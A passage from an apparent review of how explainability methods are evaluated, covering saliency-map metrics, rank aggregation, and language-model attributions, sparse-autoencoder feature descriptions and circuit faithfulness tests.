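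Tomsett and colleagues removed pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and their results suggest a similar effect. For DeepSHAP, the falls in output under the two orders had a correlation of 0.77. Some images are apparently easy to disrupt whichever pixels are removed first. Pictures of frogs, for instance, generally scored better than other classes in one order and worse in the other.

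The average scores are better evidence of a conflict, because they allow a direct comparison of the methods. Vandersmissen and Oramas compared eight methods on a ResNet-50. AdaSISE, which hides parts of the image according to patterns found inside the network, had the best Remove and Debias score at 0.166, and RISE scored almost the same at 0.170. The two differed widely on average drop, which is the percentage by which the class score falls when the photograph is multiplied by the saliency map. Lower is better, and RISE scored 14 per cent against AdaSISE's 47. Vandersmissen and Oramas call the results "generally inconclusive".

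Some differences between methods came from the texture of their maps. SmoothGrad's average drop was 97 per cent, probably because multiplying a photograph by a map of scattered dots leaves it almost black. Blurring the maps reduced the drop to 49 per cent and improved the Remove and Debias score from 0.447 to 0.185, much as in Song and colleagues' experiments.

### Useless explanations that score well

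Researchers can test a metric by giving it an explanation that is known to be useless. Several proposed axioms fail this kind of test because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, giving every pixel the same attribution satisfies them. For example, if the output is 0.9 and the image has 1,000 pixels, each pixel gets 0.0009. These attributions add up to the output, change only slightly when the image changes slightly, and are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, but they don't distinguish important pixels from unimportant ones.

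Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a similar map to test average drop in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Their map, Fake-CAM, is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top left corner. Multiplying a photograph by it changes almost nothing, so the class score hardly falls. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.38 per cent, compared with 8.61 per cent for Score-CAM, the best of the real methods. Average drop rewards a map for preserving the evidence, which Fake-CAM does by preserving almost the whole photograph.

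Poppi and colleagues also report that Fake-CAM had the highest average increase, the share of images for which the class score rises, on all six networks. But in their table, Score-CAM scored higher on two of them, ResNet-101 (47.9 per cent against 44.0) and ResNeXt-101 (47.7 against 42.4). The deletion metric, where lower is better, clearly separated Fake-CAM from the real methods. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM scored 38.1, while the real methods scored between 13.3 and 17.5.

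Their remedy is a combined score that also penalises large maps and rewards maps that stay the same when the method explains the masked photograph. Fake-CAM gets almost zero because it covers the whole image. But a fixed square covering the middle quarter of every image, which is also useless as an explanation, might still do well. It would never change, so it would get the maximum score for stability. By their formula, it would beat Score-CAM's 78.1 on ResNet-50 if its average drop was below about 34 per cent. Nobody appears to have tested such a map, but its drop could be that low because many photographs show the object in the middle.

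In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods and three dummies: a random map, an edge detector, and a bright blob in the centre of the image. They tested two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and one on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies poorly in every case. Two deletion metrics ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50. A metric that checks whether the output rises steadily as more important pixels are added ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other. On VGG-16, all the methods had very similar average ranks.

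A dummy method can get a good score even when the metric works correctly. If the object is in the centre, the blob covers pixels that may well matter to the network, and a good score for that map is correct. But the score doesn't make the procedure a good explanation method, since it ignores the network and would fail on an object near the edge. The random map's good score on deletion is harder to justify. It may have the same cause as in Wang and Wang's experiment, where scattered specks disrupted the network more than a compact hole did.

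Metrics for other properties identified the dummies that the faithfulness metrics did not. The edge detector and the blob did badly in a parameter randomisation test because neither depends on the network's weights. The random map did well in that test but badly on two robustness metrics, which measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Using several kinds of metric would therefore have excluded all three dummies, but it would not exclude a stable map that depends on the weights and highlights the hull even though the network relies on the water.

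### Reliable metrics that may measure the wrong thing

Some metrics are much more consistent than those in the first study by Tomsett and colleagues. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) used the same reliability statistics to assess metrics computed on mosaics of four photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes. They assume that a good map for the target class puts its positive attributions on the two target photographs and its negative ones on the others. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target photographs. The table gives alpha for precision across eight explanation methods.

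| Photographs in the mosaic | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Many ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Precision passes the customary threshold of 0.65 with ResNet-50 and classes that look different, but with the two dog breeds the ranking varies greatly between mosaics. The assumption behind the metric is also weaker for the dogs, because features such as black and white fur appear in all four photographs.

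Four of the methods also produce negative attributions, so Fresz and colleagues could calculate more metrics for them. One of these, sensitivity, is the share of attribution on the target photographs that is positive. On the mosaics of dogs with ResNet-50, sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98 for these four methods, while precision had an alpha of 0.24. This does not make sensitivity the better metric, because a map with only positive attributions has perfect sensitivity wherever it puts them. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, produced hardly any negative attributions, and Fresz and colleagues found that the imbalance was especially strong for classes that are hard to tell apart. The nearly perfect alpha may therefore reflect each method's usual mix of positive and negative values.

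Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that a map with a single highlighted pixel could get perfect scores if the pixel lay on a target photograph. They recommend using more than one metric to choose an explanation method for a particular model and dataset. No method did well on all of their own metrics.

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) present MetaQuantus, a general procedure for evaluating metrics. They argue that researchers can't verify a metric's score because it depends on an explanation they can't verify either. But researchers can change the image or the model by a known amount and see how the score responds. MetaQuantus requires scores to stay stable after small changes and to differ after disruptive ones, as does the group's later comparison of randomisation tests.

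These two requirements can rule out a metric that is too noisy or insensitive, but a metric that meets them isn't necessarily valid. Suppose a metric multiplies the share of attribution that lies on edges by the model's confidence. A slight change to the image would barely alter the score, and a disruptive change to the model would usually lower it. The metric could meet both requirements and still give the highest score to whichever method behaves most like an edge detector.

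### What larger comparisons found

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 explanation methods on eight datasets, ranging from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels to photographs of 224 by 224. They explained 256 correctly classified images from each dataset and tested whether each method did significantly better than a random map. On the smallest images, most methods beat the random map on nearly all metrics. On the large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which produce coarse maps, did better on some metrics, while DeepSHAP and other methods with fine-grained maps did better on the rest.

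Most of the metrics Gevaert and colleagues used also had a low alpha, and none was the most consistent on every dataset. They therefore report the share of images on which one method beats another, along with a significance test. DeepSHAP averages the results of DeepLIFT, a faster method, over several reference images. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80 per cent of images for most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT usually scored better. The results are fairly clear for each dataset, but together they don't support a general preference for either method.

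Klein, Lüth and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), which covers 17 methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset. The data include photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which are sets of points in space that represent objects. For each method, they tested whether its ranks on different metrics varied less than random ranks would. On photographs, the ranks from the 11 faithfulness metrics passed this test in 44 per cent of cases on average, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. They passed in every case for Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images, and in no case for occlusion.

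The three complexity metrics, which measure how concise a map is, passed in every case, but they rated Grad-CAM maps as complex even though these look simple to a person. Klein and colleagues suggest that the metrics treat each pixel separately, so they favour a few scattered pixels over one compact area. The metrics agree because they share this feature, so their agreement doesn't show that the result is right.

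Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually changed little between datasets and networks if the type of data stayed the same. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM-type methods, whose ranks varied between networks, and LRP, which performed differently on convolutional networks and transformers. Gevaert and colleagues found that results vary strongly between datasets, which seems to contradict this, but their datasets differed much more in image size, and they too saw fewer differences among the three collections of large photographs. The low agreement that Duan and colleagues found between datasets and networks is harder to reconcile with the stable rankings of Klein and colleagues.

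Changing the type of data had a much larger effect. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank of the 17 methods on photographs and the best of 14 on point clouds, which have far fewer input values. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because they found it consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Their table supports this for photographs, but on point clouds seven methods had a better average faithfulness rank.

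### What an average rank conceals

Klein and colleagues rank the methods on each metric and then average the ranks. This avoids averaging the raw scores, which have different units and often no clear meaning. But an average rank hides how much the metrics disagree. On photographs, DeepLIFT and LRP Attention, a method for transformers, both had an average faithfulness rank of 7.5, but DeepLIFT's ranks ranged from 2 to 14, while LRP Attention came first on three metrics and last on another. Klein and colleagues therefore also publish the standard deviation of the ranks, which was 3.4 for DeepLIFT and 6.0 for LRP Attention.

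Many of the average ranks are also close to what chance would produce. If 11 independent metrics ranked 17 methods at random, about 95 per cent of the average ranks would lie between 6.1 and 11.9. Only five methods fall outside this range on photographs. DeepLIFT SHAP (4.8) and Expected Gradients (5.9) are better, and LRP (12.5), KernelSHAP (14.3) and LIME (14.7) are worse. Since some of the metrics are closely related, the range expected by chance is probably wider.

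Using several related metrics also gives extra weight to one idea of faithfulness. LRP Attention came first on three metrics, all of which remove the most relevant pixels or regions and measure the fall in output. It came last on sufficiency. Counting the four metrics equally treats removal as three times as important as sufficiency, which is a choice about the claim being tested.

Averaging ranks also discards the size of the differences. Scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20 become ranks 1, 2 and 3, as if the two gaps were equal. The comparison between two methods can even depend on a third. Suppose one metric ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, so they tie. If a third method, C, always scores slightly worse than B, adding it makes the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A. A's average rank is then 2 and B's is 1.5, so B ranks higher although neither method's scores have changed.

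### Reporting differences and ties

Publishing the score for each image, or at least the distribution of the differences between two methods, would preserve much of the information lost in averaging. Readers could then see whether a better average comes from a small advantage on most images or a large one on a few. Tomsett and colleagues note that earlier papers reported only the means. The distribution still depends on the metric and its settings, so it shows how consistently one method scores better, but not whether it does so for the right reason.

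Controls give the scores some scale by showing whether a method beats something that ignores the model. One control isn't enough, because a random pixel order is easy for methods with compact maps to beat, and a central blob is hard to beat if most objects are in the middle. It also makes sense to leave the controls out when calculating alpha, or to report alpha with and without them, as Tomsett and colleagues did.

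Before calling two methods tied, researchers have to decide how small a difference is too small to matter. Suppose they choose 0.03 as the smallest difference worth acting on. With the numbers from the opening example, 100 images would give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from about −0.05 to 0.09. The result would be undecided, because the data would be compatible with a meaningful advantage for either method. With 10,000 images, the interval would run from 0.013 to 0.027. A would be better on average, but by too little to matter, so the methods would be tied for practical purposes. Researchers who relied on a significance test alone would report "no difference" in the undecided case and "a difference" in the practical tie.

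When scores have no clear meaning, it is hard to justify a threshold for how large the difference between two methods must be to favor one. One option is to measure how much that difference changes when researchers switch between equally reasonable replacement values. If it changes by 0.05, an advantage of 0.02 is too small to justify choosing one method over the other. Researchers would have to set the threshold before comparing the methods, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the result they want.

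Gevaert and colleagues propose that developers choose metrics by first running many of them on a small sample, discarding those with a low alpha, and keeping only one from each group of highly correlated metrics. In their example with 64 ImageNet images, they discarded every metric with an alpha below 0.3. This procedure saves computation and reduces double counting, but it favours metrics that always rank the same method highest, including any that consistently give blurred maps high scores. It could also discard a metric that correctly detects that the best method differs from image to image.

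Two proposals from 2026 would standardise what papers report. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind a study's attributions, such as what the input is compared with. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* provides a template for reporting which property a metric measures, on which models and data, and what evidence there is that it is stable and related to similar metrics. When metrics diverge, authors should state which property they prioritise and why, given how people will use the explanations. Readers can then judge the choice, but authors could still write this justification after seeing which metric favours their method.

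If two methods tie, a developer can choose the one that needs less computation. On CIFAR-10, for example, DeepSHAP's small advantage over DeepLIFT may not justify its extra computation. But methods with equal scores can still produce different maps, so users could receive different explanations for the same prediction. The developer would need to compare the attributions themselves before switching.

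## Evaluating explanations of language models

Most of the experiments described so far used image classifiers, but explanations of language models are no easier to evaluate. A language model reads a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text can draw on information from other positions. Researchers explain them in three main ways:

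- A word attribution has one number for each word of the input.
- A feature description says in ordinary language what some component inside the model responds to, such as "terms related to measurements".
- A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out one task.

### Word attributions and the amount of text removed

Deleting words from a text, like removing parts of an image, can produce an input very unlike the training data. Zhao and Shan therefore proposed softer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which erase words at random instead of cutting off the ranking at a fixed point. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, and soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability. Both compare the result with that of erasing the whole text, and higher scores are better.

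Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these scores favour methods with high attributions overall. Suppose a text has ten words. Method A gives two of them 0.81 and the other eight 0.09, while method B gives the same two 0.9 and the others 0.3. Both methods rank the words identically, but soft sufficiency keeps 2.3 words on average for A and 4.2 for B. B will probably score better just because the model sees more of the text.

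They found this effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random attributions kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Six established methods kept between 8 and 21 words and did worse than this random control, scoring between 0.032 and 0.089.

Their correction raises every attribution $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

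$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In the example, squaring B's attributions gives exactly A's, so the two methods get the same corrected score. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ and measure the area under the resulting curve.

They applied the corrected metrics to two models and five datasets. Random attributions now had the worst average sufficiency on both models. But random attributions still beat three of the eight real methods on comprehensiveness for one model, and two for the other. Although the correction removed an unfair advantage, some methods still can't be distinguished from a control.

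Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one of them it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other it led by 0.919 to 0.887, but without BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, attention weights and a method called Value Zeroing would both have scored higher. The BoolQ scores on that model lie between about 1.6 and 2.4, and a score above 1 means that partly erasing a text changed the output more than erasing it completely. Lost evidence alone would hardly explain this. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

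Another approach is to change the model instead of the metric. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model trained to restore tokens that have been replaced with a mask marker. The share of masked tokens varies randomly from none to all, so masking a word in a deletion test produces the kind of input the model was trained on. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

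This makes removal tests more credible for Steerling-8B, but it can't validate an attribution for a model trained in the usual way. A good attribution might also select every word of praise in a review and nothing else. Random masks rarely remove exactly those words, so the resulting input could still be unusual for Steerling-8B.

Researchers still evaluate new methods with the older scores. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the answers of models that read both images and text. They define a faithful attribution as one that does well in a deletion test, even if the result reflects the model's response to strange inputs rather than the loss of evidence. Their method improved the average insertion score by 7.1 per cent and the deletion score by 18.0 per cent.

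### Descriptions of internal features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite the activity $x$ of one layer as a sum of features:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_j$ and an activation $z_j$. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, but only a few are active for any one token. Researchers hope each feature stands for a single concept.

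The simplest way to find out what a neuron or feature responds to is to read the passages that activate it most. This has the same weakness as looking at a few saliency maps. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that a neuron's top examples could suggest one meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another, so someone who read examples from only one dataset would have no reason to doubt the meaning they suggested.

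Because there are so many features, researchers usually have a language model read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and write a description. A language model then uses only the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores using weight randomisation. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. In another control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. They used Llama-3.1-70B to describe 100 features from each autoencoder and to make the predictions.

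On the largest model, the results for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control with inconsistent words scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider for the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

Random networks probably do well because they still turn each word into a consistent pattern of activity. An autoencoder can then find features that respond to one word, and these are easy to describe. One feature from an untrained Pythia model responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes, although the model had not learned any of these meanings.

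To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$ in the feature's top passages. A feature that responds to a single token has $H = 0$. In trained models, $H$ rose from the early layers to the later ones, but in random models it stayed low. Some features of the trained models had a high $H$ and an accurate description, which suggests that they respond to a meaning shared by several words. Heap and colleagues regard this measure as preliminary.

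The descriptions may still be correct despite the similar scores. For example, "the word 'trainers'" would correctly describe that feature. The score measures whether a description predicts when a feature is active, but researchers have also used it as evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues reject only this second use. They don't claim that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned, and they tested only one family of models.

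### Stronger controls for feature scores

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one control, they kept each direction $d_j$ close to its random starting point throughout training. On Gemma-2-2B, the average description score was 0.88 with this restriction and 0.90 without it. The restricted autoencoders also did nearly as well, or better, when they used features to edit facts in the model, such as which country Paris is in.

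This control is only partly random, because the autoencoder could still learn part of each direction and when to activate each feature. "Close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction can have a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a stricter control that fixed the activation patterns at random, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. The description score therefore detects a severe restriction but misses a milder one.

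Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of autoencoders in general.

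Some scores do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. Its scores were 0.80 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 for a random version. For Mistral 7B, they were 0.84 and 0.68. These results don't contradict Heap and colleagues, who used different features and a different scoring method. Their finding is still a reason to be cautious about average description scores, but it doesn't apply to every way of scoring features.

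A description can also be accurate for a feature that another autoencoder would not find. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained autoencoders from different random starting points on the same layer of GPT-2. With more training data, the share of features that did not reappear fell and then levelled off above zero.

Researchers still use description scores as evidence that a model is interpretable. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons in a new type of network scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width. The comparison also includes random guessing, but not an untrained version of the new network, which would show how much of the difference comes from the design and how much from training.

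### Circuits and the choice of ablation

The best-known circuit is a set of components in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it, which means replacing the activity there with some other value. They then measure how much of the model's preference for the right name remains:

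$$\frac{\text{score for Mary} - \text{score for John, in the circuit}}{\text{score for Mary} - \text{score for John, in the full model}} \times 100$$

Researchers have to choose what replaces the ablated activity, just as they have to choose a replacement value for a pixel. Zero ablation replaces the activity with zeros, mean ablation with its average over other prompts, and resample ablation with its value on one other prompt.

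The circuit's originally reported score was 87 per cent. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with other reasonable settings and found some scores above 100 per cent or below zero. A score below zero means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, and ablating at every position in the sentence lowered it. The settings that best matched the original description of the circuit gave a typical score well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.

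The circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing its preference for the right name by the full model's. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80 per cent, but averaging the two percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit could match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

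They then showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation even when the algorithm is known. The tool Tracr converts short programs into the weights of small transformers. One such program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In the resulting model, one connection carries useful information only about each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

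An earlier study tested three search methods that used or approximated resample ablation, but its answer key was the circuit for zero ablation. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to the circuit for resample ablation and adapted two of the methods to work on connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same kind of disagreement in a newer model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every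 question. The model needs this constant signal, but nothing suggests that the neurons carry information about particular capitals. The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because it only showed that zeroing the selected neurons had a larger effect.

### Several circuits for the same task

More than one circuit can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another, which always gives the same answers, checks for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first".

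In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, there were on average about 536 ways to assign logical operations to the neurons that were consistent with their activity. Many of these circuits may differ only slightly, but the researchers also found perfect matches for two different algorithms. The number of possible explanations grew quickly with the size of the network and fell when the network was trained on several tasks at once.

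Méloux and colleagues caution that such small networks differ greatly from language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, therefore looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They found one circuit for the task with John and Mary, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. When the researchers set all other connections to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time.

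Chen and colleagues conclude that a task can have several largely separate mechanisms, all active in normal use. Their figures leave some doubt about how separate the two circuits are. The circuits shared twice the roughly 46 connections expected by chance for sets of their sizes, even though the search discouraged sharing. Removing the first circuit from the full model left about 93 per cent of the second intact, yet accuracy dropped to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Some of the shared connections may be essential to both circuits.

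The two circuits also passed a fairly easy test, since they only had to score one name higher than the other. Chen and colleagues used a different search method to compare this test with a stricter one, in which a circuit had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their combined connections under the easy test and 34 per cent under the strict one. The stricter test thus ruled out some alternatives but did not single out one circuit.

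Yavuz looked for alternatives within small groups of neurons in three newer models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but copying in the activity of 12 neurons from when the models processed a question about who the main character is made them rank Simba above Scar. This kind of copying worked in 28 of 32 cases, often with fewer than 12 neurons.

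Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, and the models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the pattern needs a larger test.

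The existence of several circuits matters more for some uses than for others. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not have to be unique if people only want to predict or control the model. Someone who wants to change an answer needs only one group of neurons that changes it. But a developer who disables a circuit to stop a model from doing something dangerous needs to know that no other circuit can produce the same behavior.
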